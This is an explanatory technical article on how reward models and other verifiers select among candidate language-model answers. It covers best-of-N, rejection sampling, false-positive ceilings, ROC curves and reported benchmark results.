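# Reward models as verifiers of language model outputs: how their errors arise and how they affect selection

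## How a reward model picks one answer from many

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, a number that should track the answer's quality. Developers of large language models use reward models during training, as a cheap substitute for human raters, and after training, to choose among finished answers. In the second use, a language model, here called the generator, produces several answers, called candidates, to the same prompt. The reward model scores each candidate, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

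A reward model used to pick one answer from many is a kind of verifier, which is anything that accepts, rejects or ranks candidates, including a suite of software tests. The reward model's score should measure the true quality of the answer, such as correctness for a mathematics problem or human preference for a piece of advice. Scores never match true quality exactly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer favours both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates.

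### Why one generator gives different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random, with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, with z equal to 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%, and repeated runs give more or less the same text.

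At a temperature above zero, a generator can produce different answers to the same question. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can change the final answer. On a counting problem, the generator may start with the right formula in one run, but in another it may split the problem into cases and omit one, so that every later line builds on the omission. For a given question, the generator therefore has some probability p of answering correctly, often well above zero and well below one. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls the deliberate use of this variation parallel scaling. The operator varies the temperature, or the worked examples in the prompt, to get diverse candidates, and a selection mechanism then picks one.

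### How developers build a reward model

Most reward models start as language models. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), developers usually replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a linear layer that has a single output. The model still takes the prompt and the answer as text, but it now outputs one number.

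The training data usually consist of pairs. For each prompt there are two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels can come from human raters, from another language model, or from a check against a known solution. Training then fits the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard form. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

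P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

and the loss for one training pair, which training tries to make small, is

loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))).

When the two scores are equal, the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other answer's.

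Both formulas depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt, and 3 to every answer to another, would not change the loss. A 4 on one prompt therefore need not indicate a better answer than a 2 on another. This doesn't affect the choice among candidates, since they all answer the same prompt, but it matters for any rule that compares a score with a fixed threshold.

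If answers are labelled correct or incorrect, developers can instead train the reward model as a classifier, so that its score estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The first trained verifiers for mathematics worked this way. If answers have numerical ratings, developers can train the model to predict the rating.

### Whole answers, single steps and prompted judges

All of these are outcome reward models, which give one score to a complete answer. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the steps before it. To rank whole solutions, the operator has to combine the step scores, commonly by taking the lowest score, the product of the scores or the last score. For example, a four-step solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 gets 0.3 if the operator uses the lowest score, 0.22 with the product and 0.9 with the last score.

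Step labels also come in two kinds, as Liu and colleagues explain. Some record whether the step is logically correct, often based on human annotation. Others estimate the step's value. The generator completes the solution many times from that point, and the label is the share of completions that reach the right final answer. A correct step may still rarely lead to the right final answer, so reward models trained on different kinds of label may disagree.

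A developer can also skip the special training and prompt a general language model to grade the answers, either one by one or against each other. This is called using a language model as a judge. The judge writes a critique and a verdict, and software extracts a score from the text. V and colleagues report that such judges often do worse on reasoning tasks than models with dedicated training, but the evidence is mixed. In 2025 tests by Malik and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork averaged 84.1 across six domains, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5 as a judge. On mathematics, however, Gemini scored 89.8 and the Skywork model 77.6.

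### Rules for choosing

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the two basic selection rules. In best-of-N, the system samples N candidates independently and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. In rejection sampling, it draws candidates one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. Best-of-N always generates N candidates and can do so in parallel, whereas the number generated in rejection sampling depends on how soon one passes.

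Voting is an alternative when answers end in something short and easy to compare, such as a number. Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer and needs no verifier, but it fails whenever the generator's most common answer is wrong. Score-weighted voting adds the reward model's scores for all candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

Suppose a generator is asked how many positive divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 24. The generator produces five candidates in the order below, and a reward model gives each a score between 0 and 1 (the scores are invented).

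| Candidate | Final answer | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | no | 0.35 |
| 2 | 24 | yes | 0.75 |
| 3 | 18 | no | 0.20 |
| 4 | 12 | no | 0.90 |
| 5 | 24 | yes | 0.60 |

The rules then disagree:

| Rule | Result | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3, on the first three | 24 (candidate 2) | yes |
| Best-of-5 | 12 (candidate 4) | no |
| Rejection sampling, threshold 0.7 | 24, after two draws | yes |
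| Rejection sampling, threshold 0.8 | 12, after four draws | no |
| Majority voting | 24, with two votes | yes |
| Score-weighted voting | 24, by 1.35 to 0.90 | yes |

Candidate 4 is a wrong answer with a high score, so it wins when there are five candidates but isn't in the pool when there are three. Its high score is also why a stricter threshold makes rejection sampling worse here. Weighted voting still picks the right answer because two moderately good scores add up to more than one very good one, but this depends on the scale of the scores. If 0.5 is subtracted from every score, best-of-5 returns the same candidate as before, but the weighted vote switches to the wrong answer, 12, by 0.40 to 0.35. Bradley–Terry training leaves this kind of shift undetermined, so weighted voting and thresholds, unlike best-of-N, need scores on a meaningful scale.

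Two rates describe how well a verifier separates correct answers from incorrect ones at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers it accepts. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 accepts one of the two correct candidates (50%) and one of the three incorrect ones (33%). At 0.8, the true positive rate falls to zero while the false positive rate stays at 33%. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Dorner and colleagues define both rates for a single question, over all the answers the generator might produce. Rates pooled over many questions can hide large differences between the questions.

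### The ceiling: pass@N

However good the verifier, selection cannot return a correct answer that the generator never produced. The probability that at least one of N candidates is correct is called pass@N. For a question that the generator answers correctly with probability p,

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 30%, pass@2 is 51% and pass@5 is 83%. Selecting with a perfect verifier would achieve these accuracies, while selecting with random scores would give 30% accuracy for any number of candidates.

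Suppose a reward model chooses between two candidates, each with an independent 30% chance of being correct. Both are correct 9% of the time, both are wrong 49% of the time, and exactly one is correct the remaining 42%. The choice matters only in that last case. If the reward model scores the correct candidate higher three times out of four, best-of-2 is right 9% + 0.75 × 42% = 40.5% of the time. That is 10.5 points better than a single sample, or half the 21-point gain a perfect reward model would give.

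Published results for several attempts are often pass@N figures, which count a task as solved if any of N attempts succeeds. Readers can easily mistake them for the accuracy a user would get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled software. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark can establish which attempt succeeded, but a user with four different answers and no such check would still have to pick one.

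The second pair of figures also shows that difficulty varies widely between tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 55.9% chance of solving every task, and its attempts were independent, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts. It solved far fewer, so many of its failures must be on tasks where extra attempts rarely help and no verifier could help either.

### How far selection moves the answers

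Best-of-N changes which answers users receive. The standard measure of this change is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the generator produces answer y with probability p(y), and the selection procedure returns it with probability q(y), the KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the answers that the procedure returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-N the usual formula, with natural logarithms, is

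KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Each possible answer has a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's output that scores below it. For a single random candidate, u is uniformly distributed. For the highest-scoring of N candidates, u has density N·u^(N−1), so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by that factor. The average of log u for the selected answer is −1/N, so the average logarithm of the factor is log N − (N − 1)/N. The factor never exceeds N, so best-of-64 makes no answer more than 64 times as likely as before.

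The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 for N = 4, 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Divergence grows more slowly than computation. Going from 64 candidates to 1,000 takes almost sixteen times the computation but less than doubles the divergence.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, the generator has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The system can at most return the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely single answer is far below 1. Long written solutions usually meet this condition because the generator hardly ever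 repeats one word for word, but short answers often do not.

The formula does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. Two reward models that rank the candidates in opposite orders produce the same KL divergence at the same N, even though one favours better answers and the other worse ones. Researchers can therefore use KL divergence to measure how strongly a procedure selects, and plot true quality against it.

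### Where developers use selection

Coding agents, which are language models that edit software and run commands, offer the clearest public examples. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Claude 4* announcement gave two scores for each new model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software repositories. For the higher, "high compute" score, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the repository's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. Anthropic did not report how many attempts it sampled, or how much the tests and the scoring model each contributed.

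The developers of the coding agent OpenHands used the same two stages. They filtered the attempts by tests, then took the one that a trained critic model scored highest. All Hands AI's 2025 post *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports a score of 60.6% with one attempt and 66.4% with five.

Companies also sell extra computation as a product setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but using parallel computation when answering. OpenAI also offers a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, from February 2026, is another mode for hard problems. Parallel computation does not require a reward model, since a system can instead combine attempts by voting or have a language model merge them into one answer.

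Developers also routinely use selection to produce training data, as Dorner and colleagues note. In this process, called rejection sampling, the generator writes many answers, a verifier filters them, and the answers that pass become examples for the next round of training. If a wrong answer passes the filter, the next model learns from it, so the error can affect more than one reader.

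## Accept-or-reject checking and the limit set by false positives

The simplest case to analyse has answers that are either right or wrong and a verifier that only accepts or rejects them. For a single question, the analysis uses the generator's accuracy p, the verifier's true positive rate t and its false positive rate f. The system returns one of the accepted candidates at random. If there are none, it returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

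### The ceiling formula

A candidate is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The verifier therefore accepts a candidate with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, and the probability that an accepted answer is correct is

ceiling = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Among N independent candidates, the verifier accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. The accuracy of the whole procedure is the product:

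accuracy = ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to candidates from several generators. Sampling more candidates moves the second factor towards 1 but does not change the ceiling, because it adds right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion. The table shows the effect for a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| Candidates | Accuracy, p = 0.2 | pass@N, p = 0.2 | Accuracy, p = 0.02 | pass@N, p = 0.02 |
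|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Before checking, the odds that an answer is right are p to (1 − p). Acceptance multiplies them by t/f, which is 9 here. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, a ceiling of 0.69, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49, a ceiling of 0.16. The same verifier is therefore fairly useful on a moderately hard question but nearly useless on a very hard one. With t = 0.9, a ceiling of 0.9 would require a false positive rate of 2.5% at p = 0.2 and 0.2% at p = 0.02.

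Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, observed this pattern on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, then had human experts check a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of the sampled answers wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. The paper also treats correct final answers reached through flawed reasoning as a problem, so some of the answers judged wrong may have had correct final answers.

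### Why false negatives are cheaper

If f is zero, the ceiling is 1 for any t above zero. A false negative discards a correct answer, but the generator can produce another. At p = 0.2, a perfect verifier needs 11 candidates to reach 90% accuracy, and a verifier that misses half of the correct answers needs 22. A verifier that accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones never exceeds 71%. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) states both limits as a theorem about best-of-N.

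The contrast is this sharp only when each error occurs alone. When f is above zero, halving t lowers the ceiling as much as doubling f. But f usually leaves more room for improvement. For example, raising t from 0.8 to 0.9 increases t/f by an eighth, while cutting f from 0.10 to 0.05 doubles it. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, therefore recommend tuning verifiers for reliable acceptances when there are many candidates.

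False negatives do reduce accuracy when there are few candidates. Iyengar tested a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified with a language model as the verifier. With a single attempt per issue, submitting only accepted patches reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a good patch that the verifier had rejected. Extra sampling does not help if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a question, for instance because the generator always writes the answer in a notation that the verifier cannot parse.

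*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from 58 studies. Rule-based checkers, which compare a final answer with a known solution, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Unit tests and language model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions. The table applies the ceiling formula to three of the survey's measured pairs of error rates.

| Verifier | t | f | Ceiling, p = 0.2 | Ceiling, p = 0.02 |
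|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Language model verifier | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects 39% of correct answers but still has a much higher ceiling than the language model verifier. The comparison is rough because the wrong answers it was tested on were artificially corrupted, whereas the other two rows come from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Despite its seemingly ideal results, the rule-based checker can't choose an answer to a new question because it needs the solution in advance. It can still filter training data.

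A model that checks its own work can have a far higher false positive rate. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), public code tests flagged 82–91% of wrong programs, and constraint checks flagged 35–56% of wrong solutions to logic puzzles. A language model flagged only 9–13% of its own wrong answers to olympiad problems, so its false positive rate f was at least 0.87. At p = 0.2, that puts the ceiling at 0.22 at most, barely above the 0.2 expected without checking.

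Reward models can also serve as yes-or-no verifiers once the operator sets a minimum score for acceptance. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, tested this on problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solves less than 30% of the time, with thresholds set to accept 5% of wrong answers. On MATH-500, one process reward model accepted 54% of correct answers, but InternLM2 Reward 7B accepted only 7%. With an average of two attempts per problem, filtering with InternLM2 yielded correct answers to 2.1% of the problems and wrong answers to 8.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two reward models tested accepted 3% and 5% of correct answers, no more than the 5% of wrong answers they accepted, so passing the threshold was no evidence that an answer was correct.

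### An experiment with flipped verdicts

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that controlled the error rates directly. A small language model, OLMo-2 1B, wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Hou then selected one answer per question using a grader that had the correct solutions, but flipped its verdicts at random with a fixed probability. Flipping 10% of verdicts gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. A randomly chosen answer was right 20.9% of the time.

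| Verifier | Measured accuracy, best-of-32 | Formula with p = 0.209 for every question |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.772 | 1.00 |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 | 0.70 |
| 30% flipped | 0.287 | 0.38 |
| 50% flipped | 0.211 | 0.21 |
| Checks the format only | 0.213 | – |

Flipping 10% of the verdicts removed 43% of the gain that a perfect verifier would have given. With 30% flipped, selection did worse than majority voting, which reached 0.455 on the same answers. Training was much less sensitive to flipped verdicts. When Hou used the grader with 10% flips as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model achieved 91% of the usual improvement in one run and 106% in another. A verifier that is good enough for training may therefore still be poor at selecting answers.

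The format-only check accepts any answer laid out as the prompt requires. On the full GSM8K test set, 94.2% of the model's answers had the right format, including essentially all of the correct ones and 93% of the wrong ones. Answers with the right format were correct 19.4% of the time, only slightly more often than the 18.3% for all answers.

The measured accuracies are below the formula's predictions because questions differ in difficulty. For any verifier with t above f, the ceiling rises steeply with p at first and then flattens. Questions with below-average p therefore lower the average ceiling more than questions with above-average p raise it, so the average ceiling is lower than the ceiling at the average p.

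The perfect verifier's score of 0.772 means that none of the 32 answers was correct for 23% of the questions. If p is zero for those questions and 0.27 for all the others, the average is still 0.209. With 10% flips, the ceiling would then be zero for the unsolved questions and 0.77 for the others, or 0.59 overall. This would account for most of the drop from 0.70 to 0.531, and differences among the other questions can account for the remainder.

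### Unit tests that pass wrong programs

Hou's flips were random, but the errors of real verifiers depend on the answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied unit tests, which run a program on example inputs. It used the few tests that come with each short programming task in the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks as the verifier, and measured correctness with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. It covered at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted every number to an integer but passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

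Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. On both benchmarks, the share of wrong programs fell almost linearly as the model's single-attempt accuracy rose. For several weaker models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so these models could not match that accuracy however many programs were sampled and checked with these tests. Much of the effect came from tasks with especially poor tests.

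Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus the ceiling and falls as the generator improves. The false positive rate f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, rises instead. On HumanEval+, Iyengar measured f at 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold. If, for illustration, Vicuna-7B solved 10% of tasks and GPT-4o 85%, and the tests accepted every correct program, wrong programs would make up 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs and 5% of GPT-4o's.

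Under the formula, extra candidates never reduce accuracy, because returning a wrong answer counts the same as returning nothing. In practice, a program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program, so Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program and 0 if nothing passed, and deducted a fixed penalty for an accepted wrong program. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even when computation carried no penalty, and with a high enough penalty the best limit was zero.

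For a single task with known p, the best choice would be either no attempts or as many as possible, since every attempt has the same odds. A small number of attempts is best because tasks vary in difficulty. Easy tasks tend to pass early, so after a run of rejections, the task is probably hard and the next accepted program is less likely to be right.

The paper's model of Llama 3.1 8B makes this concrete. It assumes that 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. From these values one can calculate the chance that the process ends at each attempt:

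| Attempt | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.061 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.7 |

Another attempt is worthwhile only while the ratio exceeds the penalty for a wrong program. The best limit is two attempts when the penalty is 1, one when it is 4, and zero when it is 10. In the measurements for the Code Llama and Command models, though, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

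The study covers 2024 models and short functions, and its measure of correctness has been questioned. Some MBPP programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and an inspection cited by Gupta and Joshi found that only about half of those it examined were wrong. The true ceilings on MBPP may therefore be higher than the study suggests.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) still found the same weakness in tests for much larger programming tasks. It strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 patches passed only because the original test didn't include a non-text password. If about 80% of accepted patches are correct, and a wrong patch does four times as much harm as a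 correct one does good, accepting them gives the user roughly no net benefit.

### Small and large budgets

False positives have little effect on accuracy when there are few candidates. Iyengar compares a verifier with an otherwise identical one that never accepts a wrong answer, and proves that their accuracies differ by at most N times the average f. If f averages 1%, the loss is at most 4 points with four candidates. With 64 candidates the bound is 64 points, which guarantees very little. In the earlier example with p = 0.02, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, accuracy with four candidates is 6.0%, against 7.0% without false positives. With 64 candidates it is 15.5%, against 68.7% without them.

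A small trial can therefore make a verifier look better than it will be at scale. Iyengar used a simulated verifier on mathematics and programming problems and fitted a power law, the usual curve for gains from repeated sampling, to results from 32 samples per problem. The curve kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, so its predictions for up to 8,192 samples were off by 7.6 points on average. Predictions from the ceiling formula were off by 1.9 points. With real public tests for contest problems, the errors were 2.8 points for the power law and 2.1 for the ceiling formula. Those tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems, so the ceiling mattered less.

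Where false positives are common, continuing after the first accepted answer also wastes some of the budget. An accepted candidate chosen at random is no more likely to be correct than the first one, so stopping there loses no accuracy. On the contest problems, stopping early used 5–25% less of the budget.

When many questions share a limited number of attempts, a false positive also stops work on a question that is still unsolved. Bae simulated a system that directs attempts to the questions most likely to be solvable, judging by another model's past results. For a small model on competition mathematics, with an average of 16 attempts per question, this solved 11.1 percentage points more questions than taking the questions in turn. The advantage did not shrink when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but it fell to 0.6 points when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong ones. Under either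 method, most of the questions the model had almost no chance of solving then left the queue because the verifier had accepted a wrong answer.

### Asking the judge again

A language model judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, so an operator might ask several times and take the majority. This reduces random variation but amplifies any consistent tendency. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 75% of the time, a majority of three independent calls accepts it 84% of the time, while an acceptance rate of 25% falls to 16%. If the judge always gives the same verdict, repeating the question has no effect.

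Majority voting therefore raises the ceiling only if it raises t/f. Iyengar tested this with stored verdicts from eight language model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. Each call went to one of the eight at random, so the experiment measures the benefit of consulting different judges more than the benefit of asking the same judge again. The table compares a single call with a majority vote over nine calls.

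| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in t | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Change in f | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Average ceiling, one call | 0.718 | 0.569 |
| Average ceiling, nine calls | 0.717 | 0.638 |
| Change in accuracy, 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that most judges share. On GPQA, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, and the extra calls helped. The extra calls also used computation that could have produced more candidates. When Iyengar counted each call as the same amount of computation as one new answer, always using nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best division of the budget on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always using one call scored 0.1 and 2.6 points below it.

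Judges that use different models can still make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models carried as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 classification items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Adding a second check of a different kind, and accepting only answers that pass both, can lower f much further. If two checks each have t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and err independently, together they have t = 0.81 and f = 0.01, and the ceiling at p = 0.02 rises from 0.16 to 0.62. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) applies this idea to small models that judge mathematics badly because they make arithmetic mistakes. A model first writes code to check the calculations in each candidate answer, and a reward model then scores only the candidates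 that pass. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model choosing among its own answers outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one on the MATH benchmark.

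## Ranking by score and the top end of the score range

A reward model outputs graded scores, so the operator can choose the minimum score an answer needs to pass. Raising this threshold lowers both the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f. The answers that pass become more reliable if the higher threshold removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones, and less reliable if the highest scores belong mostly to wrong answers. Best-of-N has no threshold, but wrong answers with high scores affect it too, because the winner among many candidates almost always comes from the top of the score range.

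### The ROC curve for one prompt

The ROC curve for a prompt, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, runs from (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that no answer passes, to (1, 1), where every answer passes. The slope at any point is the factor by which the corresponding score multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. If a narrow band of scores contains 6% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones, the slope there is 3, and a score in that band triples the odds. With p = 0.2, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. On a concave curve the slope never increases from left to right, so a higher score never means a lower probability of being correct.

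The usual summary of the curve is the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The area is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. For a given p, it determines the accuracy of best-of-2, which is p² + 2p(1 − p) × area.

A curve that pools answers to many prompts can overstate how well a verifier ranks answers to the same prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar measured an area under the curve of 0.79 for a language model verifier when comparing patches across all tasks, but 0.75 when comparing patches for the same task. The verifier tended to give higher scores to patches for easier tasks, which raises the pooled area but doesn't help to choose between patches for the same task.

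Increasing N moves selection towards the bottom-left corner of the curve. On average, 1/(N + 1) of the generator's output scores higher than the winner of best-of-N, which is 33% for N = 2 and 1.5% for N = 64. Rejection sampling behaves similarly. If one answer in N passes the threshold, finding one that passes takes N candidates on average.

### Accuracy at the strict end

Dorner and colleagues proved at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations that, for a given prompt, the accuracy of both rules depends only on p and the ROC curve. Two verifiers with the same curve therefore give the same accuracy, however they produce their scores.

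Let T(f) be the true positive rate on the curve at false positive rate f. Rejection sampling without a cap on the number of draws always returns an accepted answer, so its accuracy equals the ceiling from the previous section:

accuracy = pT(f) / (pT(f) + (1 − p)f)

average number of candidates = 1 / (pT(f) + (1 − p)f).

As the threshold rises, f approaches zero and the number of candidates grows. If the curve starts at the origin, T(f) is close to T′(0) × f for small f, where T′(0) is the slope at the origin. Then f cancels, and the accuracy approaches

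limit = T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p).

If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, the curve starts above the origin instead, and accuracy reaches 1.

For best-of-N, it is easiest to calculate the probability that a wrong answer wins. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. Suppose a share f of the wrong answers scores higher than this candidate. Another candidate then scores lower with probability ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − T(f)), and all N − 1 others must do so. Averaging over f gives

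accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)N ∫ ψ(f)^(N−1) df, with f from 0 to 1.

When N is large, ψ(f)^(N−1) is negligible except near f = 0, where ψ(f) is about 1 − (1 − p + pT′(0))f. The integral is then about 1 / (N(1 − p + pT′(0))), and the accuracy approaches the same limit as for rejection sampling.

Many language model judges give whole-number scores, so several candidates can tie for the top score. Iyengar proved that best-of-N accuracy then converges, as N grows, to the share of correct answers among those with the top score. If 20% of answers are correct (p = 0.2) and a judge gives 10 out of 10 to 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the limit is 60%.

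Real verifiers differ in how reliable their top scores are. Iyengar tested Saad-Falcon and colleagues' score, which combines many weak verifiers, on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 answers gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from selecting with a single judge call per answer.

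### Two verifiers with the same area

Suppose the generator is right 20% of the time, and two verifiers have ROC curves made of straight segments:

- Curve A runs from (0, 0) to (0.02, 0.4) to (1, 1). The top band of scores contains 40% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones.
- Curve B runs from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.722) to (1, 1). The top band contains 10% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The next band is much better, with 62% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

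Both curves have an area of 0.69, so best-of-2 is right 26% of the time with either verifier. But the slope at the origin is 20 for A and 1 for B, so the limit is 4/4.8 = 0.83 for A and 0.2 for B, and B's limit is no better than choosing at random.

| Average number of candidates | A, rejection sampling | A, best-of-N | B, rejection sampling | B, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
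| 2 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under A, 9.6% of all answers fall in the top band, and 83% of those are correct. Best-of-N returns an answer from the top band if at least one of the N candidates is in it, so its accuracy is 0.833 × (1 − 0.904^N) + 0.133 × 0.904^N, where 0.133 is the fraction of answers below the top band that are correct.

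Under B, rejection sampling reaches its highest accuracy, 0.38, with a threshold that accepts the top two bands and needs 2.6 candidates on average. A stricter threshold removes the band that contains most of the correct answers, and accuracy falls back to 0.2. Best-of-N peaks at 0.31 with five candidates. An operator using rejection sampling can leave the threshold at its best value, but with best-of-N the only way to avoid the decline past the peak is to sample fewer candidates.

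B is the better verifier for rejection sampling with two candidates on average, but with sixteen, A is more than four times as accurate as B. So an average measure of discrimination, such as the area under the curve, does not determine how well selection works at large N.

Dorner and colleagues proved that best-of-N accuracy never falls as N grows if answers are either right or wrong and the curve is concave. B's decline therefore also requires a non-concave curve, and B's curve has a slope of 1 in the top band and 3.1 in the next.

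### Rejection sampling compared with best-of-N

If the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates. With a perfect verifier and p = 0.2, rejection sampling is always right and takes five draws on average, whereas best-of-5 is right only 67% of the time because sometimes all five candidates are wrong.

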